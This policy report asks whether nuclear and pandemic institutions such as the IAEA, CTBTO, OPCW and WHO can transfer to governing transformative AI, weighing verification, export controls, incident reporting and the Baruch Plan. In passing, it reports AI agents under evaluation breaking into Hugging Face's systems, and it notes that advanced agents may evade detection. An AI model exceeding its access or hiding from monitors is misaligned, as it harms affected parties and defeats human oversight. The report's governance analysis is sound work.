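# Nuclear and pandemic institutions as an asset for governing AI

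## What has been built against nuclear and pandemic risk, and what governing AI requires

Since 1945, governments have built many institutions to guard against nuclear war and epidemic disease, two dangers that no country can handle alone. These institutions employ inspectors, run worldwide sensor networks, license exports, keep communication lines open between rival governments and send doctors to outbreaks. Rapid progress in artificial intelligence has raised the question of whether any of them could help with the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

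Governments and charitable foundations pay for nuclear and pandemic work, and if that work also prepares the world for AI, they have one more reason to keep paying. Some people think it does. Others think the old institutions are poorly suited to AI, or that a funder who cares about AI should pay for AI governance directly. In this report, capacity means the trained people, equipment, routines, legal powers and working relationships that let an institution do its job. Transfer means using capacity built for one field in another, and spillover means the benefit that money spent on nuclear or pandemic risk brings to AI governance.

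### Five kinds of capacity

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, and several international bodies exist mainly to do it. In 1993 South Africa disclosed that it had secretly built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed the production records and visited the sites to check that no weapons material had gone missing.

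Export control regimes, which are groups of supplier states that agree on which sensitive goods to license and which buyers to refuse, act earlier, before anyone has built a weapon. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier states began meeting in London the next year, and the group now has 48 members. It has no treaty or inspectors. Each government licenses its own exporters against shared lists and tells the others when it refuses a sale, so that the buyer cannot simply turn to another member.

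The standard example of crisis communication is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two capitals took hours to arrive, and the following June the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link. It carried text because speech is easier to misunderstand. The hotline is an obvious precedent for a US–China incident channel on AI, a standing line through which the two governments could warn or question each other about a dangerous event.

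Public-health and emergency response depends mostly on people who can travel at short notice and know what to do when they arrive. The United States started its Epidemic Intelligence Service in 1951, during the Korean War, when officials feared a biological attack. The service trained doctors and scientists for two years by sending them to real outbreaks. No such attack happened, and the trainees spent their careers working on polio, smallpox and food poisoning.

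Expert communities are the least formal kind of capacity and the hardest to itemise in a budget. In July 1957, twenty-two scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Canada, to discuss nuclear weapons. The Pugwash conferences continued for decades, and American and Soviet scientists used them to work through ideas on test bans and missile defence in private before their governments were ready to.

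These institutions cost very different amounts to keep running. A hotline needs operators and maintenance, while an inspectorate needs salaries every year and loses expertise whenever an experienced inspector leaves.

### Four international bodies

The IAEA, based in Vienna, was founded on 29 July 1957, after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech called for an agency to spread civil nuclear technology and monitor its use. The agency promotes nuclear technology for power, medicine and agriculture. It also applies safeguards, which are declarations, measurements and inspections used to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires all its members without nuclear weapons to accept these safeguards. The agency has 182 member states and had about 2,550 staff in 2022.

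The CTBTO, also in Vienna, has been preparing since 1996 for a treaty that would ban all nuclear test explosions. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. With roughly 300 staff, the organisation already runs a nearly complete worldwide network of about 300 stations and laboratories, which detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactivity. It cannot inspect a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

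The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) opened in The Hague in 1997, when the chemical weapons ban took effect. It has 193 member states and about 500 staff. Its inspectors verified the destruction of every stockpile that its members declared, some 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The last of it was destroyed in the United States in 2023. Inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants to check that none are making weapons.

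The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948 and based in Geneva, is the largest of the four. It had 194 member states at the start of 2025 and more than 9,000 staff before the recent cuts. Its International Health Regulations require states to report dangerous outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them. The WHO then advises, coordinates and sends help, but its teams can enter a country only if its government agrees.

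An international body can perform only the tasks that its founding treaty allows, which are its mandate. None of these four treaties mentions AI.

### What governing AI may require

People who want to govern transformative AI disagree about how strict the rules should be, but most of the work falls under six functions. A national regulator could perform several of them. The case for international governance is that companies train models in one country and sell them in others.

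| Function | What it could involve for AI | Nuclear or pandemic counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assessment of risk | One scientific account, open to all governments, of what AI systems can do and how they fail | WHO expert committees that judge how serious an outbreak is |
| Standards | Common tests and safety requirements for models | IAEA safety standards for reactors |
| Checking compliance | Inspection of models, companies or data centres against an agreed limit | IAEA safeguards, OPCW inspections |
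| Limiting access to key inputs | Licences for the sale of compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models | The Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Warning of incidents | Prompt notice to other governments when a system escapes control or somebody misuses it | The hotline, outbreak reports to the WHO |
| Response | Shutting down the systems involved and repairing the damage | Outbreak teams |

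An incident in the summer of 2026 involved several of these at once. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. A UN panel of scientists, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, studied the breach and concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable ones. The panel also thought a local failure could spread across borders, which is the argument for treating AI safety as a matter between states as well as within companies.

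The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council that September. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that they asked for common standards for testing models and for better disclosure of incidents. These are two of the six functions, and they do not include inspection, which is the contentious one.

Fields other than nuclear and pandemic risk also offer models. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, pointed to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where people learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. Lu added that these practices may fall short as AI agents grow more autonomous, and that people will have to adapt them.

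### Four routes of transfer

Capacity built in one field can help another in four ways: extending an existing body, copying its design, reusing a tool or moving people. Arguments about "an IAEA for AI" often fail to distinguish between these, although each requires something very different of the existing institution.

Extending a body means giving it a new task. The IAEA's inspectors had been counting nuclear material, but after the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 the agency took on a much larger role in preventing and handling reactor accidents. The equivalent for AI would be for the IAEA's member states to send its inspectors to data centres. Extension carries over a body's staff, laboratories and legal standing together, but it works only if the members agree to it and the body is working well when they do.

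Copying a design means building a new organisation on an old plan. The drafters of the chemical weapons ban did this in part when they gave the OPCW a system of declarations and routine inspections like the IAEA's. A new agency for AI could follow the same plan without employing any nuclear inspectors. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy, quoted in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), judged an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is difficult to control. This route gives a funder less reason to support the IAEA itself, since anyone can copy its statute whether or not its budget grows next year, though it is harder to copy the knowledge of people who understand why a clause failed in practice.

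A tool developed by one institution can be used elsewhere without that institution or its rules. The CTBTO's stations are designed to detect nuclear explosions, but they also pick up undersea earthquakes, and after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami the organisation began passing its data to tsunami warning centres. Tools that could be reused for AI include the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors leave behind to show whether anyone has touched a piece of equipment.

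People are the easiest part of nuclear and pandemic institutions to transfer to AI governance. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, coordinates the secretariat of the scientific panel on AI. He was earlier India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where states negotiate over nuclear and other weapons. A career like Gill's requires no treaty amendment, but it does require someone to have funded the earlier work in disarmament.

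### AI governance in December 2026

Most frontier AI companies are American, and the United States governs them largely through agreements with them. On 29 September 2026, six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

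It had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the ones listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also hire their own auditors, whereas an IAEA inspector works for an agency of 182 states rather than for the plant.

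The federal government also reviews frontier systems under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June. The framework's terms were still confidential on 9 September, when a group of advocacy organisations asked the president, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish them.

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the news site Transformer described three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest towards inspection by placing government evaluators inside AI companies.

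The European Union already has binding powers. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office gained the authority to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In the sequence described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office starts by demanding information. If the answers are insufficient, or its scientific advisers raise an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and require access to it, including its source code. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

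National AI safety or security institutes do much of the technical testing. Britain and the United States created the first two in November 2023, and in May 2024 ten countries, not including China, and the EU agreed to form a network of them. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, coordinates the network, which runs joint testing exercises. The American institute has changed its name twice, most recently in October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Both institutes test AI models by agreement with the companies that make them. Some institutes, such as Japan's, with about 23 employees, are much smaller than the bodies in Vienna and Geneva.

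The UN General Assembly created two processes in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write reports on AI outside the military domain. Under the panel's terms, these reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel issued its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its co-chair Yoshua Bengio warned at the release that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

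The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half. Governments, companies and civil society held its first session in Geneva that July, and the co-chairs closed the cycle in September with an 18-page summary. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the forum's inclusiveness makes it legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder.

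No worldwide body has the power to inspect an AI company or a data centre. The EU's AI Office comes closest, but its authority covers only providers that serve the European market. An international inspectorate would need at least the consent of the United States, which has opposed international governance of AI twice this year. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the American delegation to the February summit argued for "the rejection of global governance". In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country rejects any international scheme to govern AI.

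Other governments are taking the opposite position. Aguirre notes that Finland and Norway led 22 countries that week in declaring that AI must stay under human control. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that in November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked states to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks. The next formal occasion is the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must seek common understandings on priorities, but governments still differ over the "institutional forms" AI governance should take, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

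## The case that this capacity carries over to AI

Supporters of this view first argue that governments have handled dangers of this size before. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) write in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland. Ahmet Üzümcü ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from 2010 to 2018, during which it oversaw the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons.

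Past success does not by itself show that the old institutions deserve money today. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Governing transformative AI requires functions that nuclear and pandemic institutions already perform.
2. The capacity to perform those functions takes decades to build.
3. AI may leave governments only years to prepare.
4. Some of the existing capacity is general enough to reuse.
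5. Therefore, keeping that capacity alive has value beyond the purpose for which governments built it.

The argument depends on all four premises. If governments had thirty years, they could build AI institutions from nothing, and if an inspectorate took only a year to set up, nobody would need to keep one in reserve. Keeping this capacity is like holding a financial option. A yearly payment buys the ability to act quickly later, and the option is worth most when the need is uncertain and the asset is hard to replace. The conclusion is only that the capacity has some value for AI, and how much remains an open question.

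### The functions AI needs

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" became common in the spring of 2023. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman and two colleagues, proposed an international authority over any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely companies could deploy their models. The threshold would have exempted all of OpenAI's products at the time. Altman was still calling for a body like the IAEA at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026).

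The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded and Robinson chaired at the time, made a similar appeal in the same month as OpenAI. They asked for a treaty creating an AI safety agency, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, because they thought uncoordinated national responses would not be enough. Greminger (2026), in a Geneva speech this July, still described AI regulation as national, reactive and disjointed.

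Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, divides the IAEA's work into setting safeguards standards, monitoring and inspecting, and spreading the benefits of nuclear technology. An International AI Agency would do all three for the largest AI models. Combining them would give states a reason to join, because those that accept the checks would also get access to advanced chips and the benefits of AI.

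The International Health Regulations already set governments a deadline for reporting outbreaks. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) calls for a fixed legal deadline for reporting AI incidents, along with registration of frontier models and audits that cover companies' testing environments. August describes auditing a university chatbot that had opened students' personal records without needing them. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record because no rule required one.

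Robinson, Üzümcü, The Elders and OpenAI all argue mainly from this similarity in functions. The similarity is a good reason to want inspection and incident reporting for AI. These advocates say little about the separate question of whether the people who now inspect reactors or track outbreaks could do that work.

### Decades to build, perhaps years to prepare

In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson (2023) put more weight on the time the IAEA had to develop than on its functions. The agency opened in 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it most of its inspection work, did not take effect until 1970. They call the intervening years a grace period, in which the agency developed expertise and earned legitimacy, so that it was ready when the treaty took effect. The agency needed the practice, since its first safeguards, as Belfield notes, covered only research reactors and small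 power reactors.

Founding the agency had also been slow. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary by Karryl Kim Sagun-Trajano, traces the call for nuclear regulation to December 1945, when the physicist Alvin Weinberg addressed a US Senate committee. The treaty entered into force twenty-four years after that hearing.

Backovsky and Bryson conclude that governments should found an AI agency at once, so that it can mature before there is a treaty to enforce. The same dates can also be used to defend the old institutions, since an inspectorate that took thirteen years to mature would be hard to replace. A new agency and the old institutions would compete for money, but delay strengthens the case for the old ones. Governments have not founded the agency since Backovsky and Bryson wrote in 2023, and each year without it leaves less time for it to mature before a treaty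 and makes the world more dependent on whatever capacity it already has.

The time remaining can only be forecast. In May 2023, OpenAI thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and three and a half of those years have passed. Belfield expects the institutions to take "years or decades". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear regime took decades and still has gaps, while AI is advancing fast enough to require quicker work.

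Belfield proposes to get round the problem by building in stages, without waiting for a treaty. National AI safety institutes would first test new models and share their results. Governments would then turn the institutes' common methods into standards at the regular AI summits, check whether companies were following them, and finally try out inspections of data centres. The plan builds on the existing AI safety institutes and uses the IAEA only as a template.

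### What is general enough to reuse

Critics most often attack the premise that this capacity can be reused for AI, because AI is software, changes quickly and comes mostly from private companies. Supporters reply that making AI is still a physical process. Backovsky and Bryson point out that computation takes space and energy, that data centres need guarding much as nuclear plants do, and that American controls on chip exports already resemble those on nuclear equipment.

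Belfield reports that each of the dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses) controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes a similar point in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, noting that there are nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and one ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Belfield's comparison is the better evidence because it counts manufacturers in both cases, whereas Brundage compares companies with states.

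The argument holds only while frontier AI needs enormous data centres. On the trends Belfield cites, the largest training run of 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made such large data centres unnecessary.

Even if chips are easy to monitor, nuclear inspectors may not be the right people to monitor them. On Brundage's account, an AI agency would need both access to chip supply chains and data centres, and credibility. Governments would have to negotiate the access afresh. The reusable part is the credibility, which comes from an international staff with rigorous procedures whom nearly all parties trust to establish facts without favouring a side. Backovsky and Bryson also value independence, and cite Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director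 general, who contradicted the United States before the Security Council in 2003 over weapons in Iraq. An agency earns that kind of reputation over years, not from its statute, and it is hard to see how a new body could borrow it.

The researcher Mauricio Baker is also optimistic. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, he argues that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods and institutions in advance. Brundage, Belfield and Baker all rely on the premise that existing capacity can be reused for AI, which they find plausible because compute is physical. This reasoning does not support the pandemic half of the case, which advocates have developed much less fully.

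### Three claims inside "an IAEA for AI"

People who cite the IAEA in discussions of AI may want existing bodies to govern AI or new bodies to copy them, or they may think the existing bodies' habits and people matter more than either approach.

Hardly any prominent advocates ask for the IAEA itself to inspect data centres, although that role would be an obvious reason to keep the agency strong. The Elders said in 2023 that no existing agency had the mandate and expertise for the whole task of governing AI. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told RIA Novosti in July 2026 that he was no great supporter of what some call AI governance, because developments in Russia, China and the United States are too complex to put "in one bag" and pretend to govern. But he thinks one of the agency's working methods would suit AI. He recommended working with leading AI companies to secure minimum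 guarantees, as the agency works with Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom.

Most proposals favor copying existing institutions for AI. OpenAI, The Elders, Belfield and Sagun-Trajano want a new agency, and Backovsky and Bryson would accept either a new one or a much stronger version of an existing AI body. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a catalogue of seven institutional models in the literature on international AI governance, in which the IAEA is among the most frequent examples of a body that enforces rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the IAEA and OPCW systems as the strongest precedents for enforceable limits on AI.

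Much of what Hatz values in nuclear history, like copying the old institutions, does little to support their budgets. Hatz argues that researchers use this history for its vocabulary, its warnings and its examples of bold proposals, and that none of these requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Historians could still teach that lesson if reactor inspections ended.

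### The argument from habit

Claims about habits and people are less common in the debate, but they give the best reason for continued funding. The argument is that officials who have negotiated with a rival, inspected its sites and exchanged data with it can reach the next agreement more easily.

Much of the work of an agreement comes before anyone signs it. Each side has to find out who on the other side can make decisions, agree on what the key terms mean, work out how to prove compliance to inspectors without revealing secrets, and persuade its own security services to allow the visits. Officials who have done this once know which compromises were acceptable and whom to call. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's missile sites, and the United States created an On-Site Inspection Agency to manage the visits. The same agency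 later handled inspections under the START treaty of 1991, so those inspections began with trained escorts, interpreters and procedures already in place.

Belfield expects data centre inspections under an AI agreement to raise information security problems like those the IAEA faces, since an inspector could learn or leak things that a company or state wants to protect. Hatz's review also covers Jeffrey Ding's work on American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China over nuclear safety. Ding found that more complex safety technology required more trust and technical cooperation between the two sides, because sharing it risked exposing sensitive information. If AI safety methods are similarly complex, governments will need some of that trust before they can share them.

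This argument does not depend on AI having an equivalent of uranium, so most objections about differences between the technologies do not apply to it. Upkeep matters under this argument because a working relationship ends when the people in it retire. However, trust between two nuclear establishments may not extend to AI companies, whose engineers have no working relationships with arms inspectors.

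Some people from the nuclear and pandemic fields have already shown that they are willing to work on AI. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former head of the WHO, signed a declaration on AI that The Elders issued in March 2026. British Pugwash, the British branch of the scientists' movement, has published the joint declaration on AI and nuclear weapons that a Nobel laureates' assembly adopted at the Vatican in July. Their involvement does not show that an agreement has become any easier to reach.

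### Where supporters disagree

Supporters disagree about who should build the new system. The Elders want the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission draft a treaty. Belfield would start with the United States and its allies, and deny advanced chips to countries that do not comply with the agency's safeguards. Backovsky and Bryson also want American leadership, in partnership with the European Union and possibly China.

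Backovsky and Bryson cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to show that American reluctance need not prevent a new institution from succeeding. The Reagan administration rejected such a body in 1985 but helped found it in 1988, and it was built on two UN agencies that Backovsky and Bryson describe as mostly dysfunctional. The example suggests that a successful body can grow from predecessors in poor condition, which is encouraging for anyone starting a new institution but complicates the case for defending the old ones.

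In *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series written with a co-author, Hatz warns that restricting chips could deepen the split between rival blocs and even provoke an arms race. The original nuclear bargain offered peaceful technology in return for limits on weapons, but AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material to limit. The series suggests "if-then commitments" instead, under which development continues until tests reveal a dangerous capability that the parties have defined beforehand.

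They also disagree about how much to leave to companies. OpenAI proposed that companies begin voluntarily and national governments follow. In a statement from The Elders after the 2024 Seoul AI summit, Robinson rejected reliance on voluntary agreements and asked for binding global rules.

The proposals differ most on what the system is for. OpenAI wanted its agency to concentrate on existential risk, while The Elders' declaration of March 2026 broadens AI safety to include social, political and economic effects. Belfield's agency would promote frontier AI as well as check it, whereas the Vatican declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls for verification to make a coordinated slowdown possible. Inspectors could serve either aim, but they would check different things for each, and a government willing to admit them for one might well refuse them for the other.

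## The case that nuclear and pandemic models fit AI badly

Several of the people who reject an "IAEA for AI" come from the nuclear field. Patricia Lewis ran the international security programme at Chatham House, a London think tank, and Yasmin Afina joined the UN's institute for disarmament research. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) call the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful but conclude that similar methods would not work for AI. They argue that the agency's success depends on physical properties of nuclear material that software lacks.

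### What the differences break

Nuclear safeguards involve counting uranium and plutonium, so a shortfall shows that some has gone. The materials also have distinctive signatures, so inspectors can detect undeclared work from tiny traces. A trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, so a count would find nothing missing. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that reactors and centrifuges are fairly easy to notice when they cross a border, whereas nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly. Users can also remove a model's safety limits cheaply by training it a little further on dangerous data.

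Any scheme for tracking finished AI models would fail because the models are files that can be copied. Copying matters less for the training of frontier models, which still takes a great many chips, and governments can at least try to control chips as they control uranium.

Inspectors also need to know what counts as a violation. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use. They cite American arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. AI has no such line, since a system that helps chemists find drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. But they draw the nuclear line too sharply. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb fuel, and France reprocesses spent fuel for its power stations. Much of the line exists because diplomats agreed on it. They could try to agree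 on one for AI, though violations would be harder to detect.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how nuclear inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. The inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads. Any trained expert can repeat such a measurement and compare it with an agreed standard. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have not yet produced a test for dangerous behaviour that experts everywhere would accept.

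Vadim Kozyulin, the Russian analyst who doubted in October that an AI counterpart to the IAEA would appear, told Lenta.ru that people who call for a comprehensive ban have to explain how anyone would verify it. He thought verification was practically impossible in technical terms. Developers may keep their most advanced work secret, the technology has a vast number of users, and companies can build it into many other systems. This argument is convincing against a total ban, but a limit on only the largest training runs would involve far fewer places to check.

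Private companies also lead AI development. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, which owned and paid for nearly all important nuclear technology in the early decades. A government that signs an AI treaty would be promising that companies will comply, even though it may not understand their research. Other treaties have managed to cover private companies. OPCW inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants, and the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. Klyman and Piliero would like a similar rule for AI.

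It is also unclear what level of AI a country would consider enough. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can strike back after any attack, while AI has no obvious point beyond which more adds little. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a country's first bomb, however crude, changes its position in the world at once, while better AI brings advantage gradually. Arms control treaties have usually set a number that both sides could accept, but with AI each side would have reason to want a little more than any treaty allowed.

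Any number would also go out of date. Fujimoto and Benz observe that negotiations are slow and that the state of the art may advance before they finish. CNAS's *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023), from a Washington think tank, calls it "likely a pipe dream" to build a nuclear-style institution fast enough to match AI. Supporters of the old institutions cite AI's speed as a reason to keep them, since there may be no time to build new ones. That argument works for staff and laboratories, which a government can redirect, but works badly for treaty definitions, which all the parties have to renegotiate.

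These objections apply to some kinds of AI more than others. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2024), concludes that a nuclear-style structure may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and has physical assets that can be monitored. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, the report suggests the governance of genetic engineering as a model instead.

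### Pandemic models

Critics have written much less about pandemic institutions. In *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, Kaushik and Korda complain about prominent people who vaguely liken misaligned AI to pandemics, but they are criticizing alarmist news coverage more than the WHO. The case against a WHO for AI has to start from how outbreaks differ from AI.

No government gains from a natural epidemic. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War, and neither lost anything by the other's success. A lead in AI brings wealth and military power, so a government may see a request to share information or slow down as asking it to give up an advantage. Biological weapons are a closer match to AI because a state can hope to gain from them, and cooperation on them has been far less successful. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them and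 then ran a large secret weapons programme, and states never agreed on a protocol for verifying the ban.

A virus can evolve resistance to a drug, but it cannot respond to rules as companies can, by moving abroad to escape a regulator or redesigning a product to fall just under a legal threshold. Klyman and Piliero cite Nvidia's repeated circumvention of American limits on chip exports. Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI accidents to be harder to manage than nuclear ones because AI systems, unlike bombs and power plants, are adaptive and intelligent. People who track diseases can also assume that a pathogen is not trying to avoid detection, which may not be safe to assume about an advanced AI agent.

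Governments can be reluctant to report outbreaks even when they all want the disease gone. People in southern China were falling ill with SARS in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until the following February. In November 2021 South Africa promptly announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days other countries had banned travellers from the region. Governments know they can lose trade and tourism by reporting an outbreak, and the International Health Regulations contain no penalty for failing to report one. Reporting an AI incident carries similar risks. The company could lose customers and see its share price fall, and its government may worry about giving secrets to a rival. A legal deadline for reporting AI incidents would therefore run into the same reluctance.

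Klyman and Piliero do borrow an idea from biology, though it comes from laboratory safety rather than the networks that track outbreaks. They suggest that developers assess an advanced model's risks in a secure facility before releasing it, as laboratories do for experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

### The Baruch Plan

Even a well-designed body needs governments to agree about the danger. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues from nuclear history that states act together only after they accept that a threat is credible and agree on what it is. In June 2023, Stewart thought nobody had established a credible path from AI to global catastrophe, and Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence of one.

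Their judgement of the evidence has become dated, particularly since AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems this year, but governments still disagree about global rules. That disagreement goes back to internet regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes how the United States, the European Union and China came to regulate the internet on different principles, and expects similar divisions over AI.

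Klyman and Piliero trace nuclear governance to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that AI governance will not require a similar catastrophe. But even a catastrophe might not be enough to bring about international control. Governments knew in 1946 what an atomic bomb did to a city, and the first attempt at such control still failed within a year.

The attempt began with a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. In a March 1946 report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely drafted, the committee argued that inspections alone could not prevent an arms race. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear activity with a military use. Countries could keep power reactors, and the authority would supply the fuel. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so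 that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch changed it. His June 1946 version left mining and refining to private industry, promised "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and removed the great powers' veto on atomic matters. It also required a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn what it wanted and then abandon the process with little to lose. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said much the same at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union could bargain only with information about its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Baruch wanted both disclosed before deciding whether to continue.

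The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days by proposing the opposite order, in which states would first destroy all atomic weapons, within three months of a treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks, and the first Soviet test came in August 1949.

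Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better drafting would have saved the Baruch Plan. Historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of control, and inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a mortal threat to Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single case, and that the great powers' interests were less sharply opposed in 2021 than in 1946. The IAEA of 1957 was far more modest than the Baruch Plan. In the blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei concludes from this that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology.

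### How a wrong template does harm

Critics think a poorly chosen model could leave governments worse off than if they had never tried it, not just waste some of their time. The events of 1946 support part of that claim.

One danger is a permanent division between countries that have the technology and countries that do not. Hatz reviews work at RAND that contrasts Baruch's plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb out of other hands. The treaty recognised five nuclear powers and asked all other countries to forgo the weapon, and many of them have resented it ever since. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together hold more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. A limit on large training runs imposed today could keep those two countries ahead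 indefinitely, and the rest would have much the same reason to refuse it as the Soviet Union had to refuse Baruch's plan in 1946.

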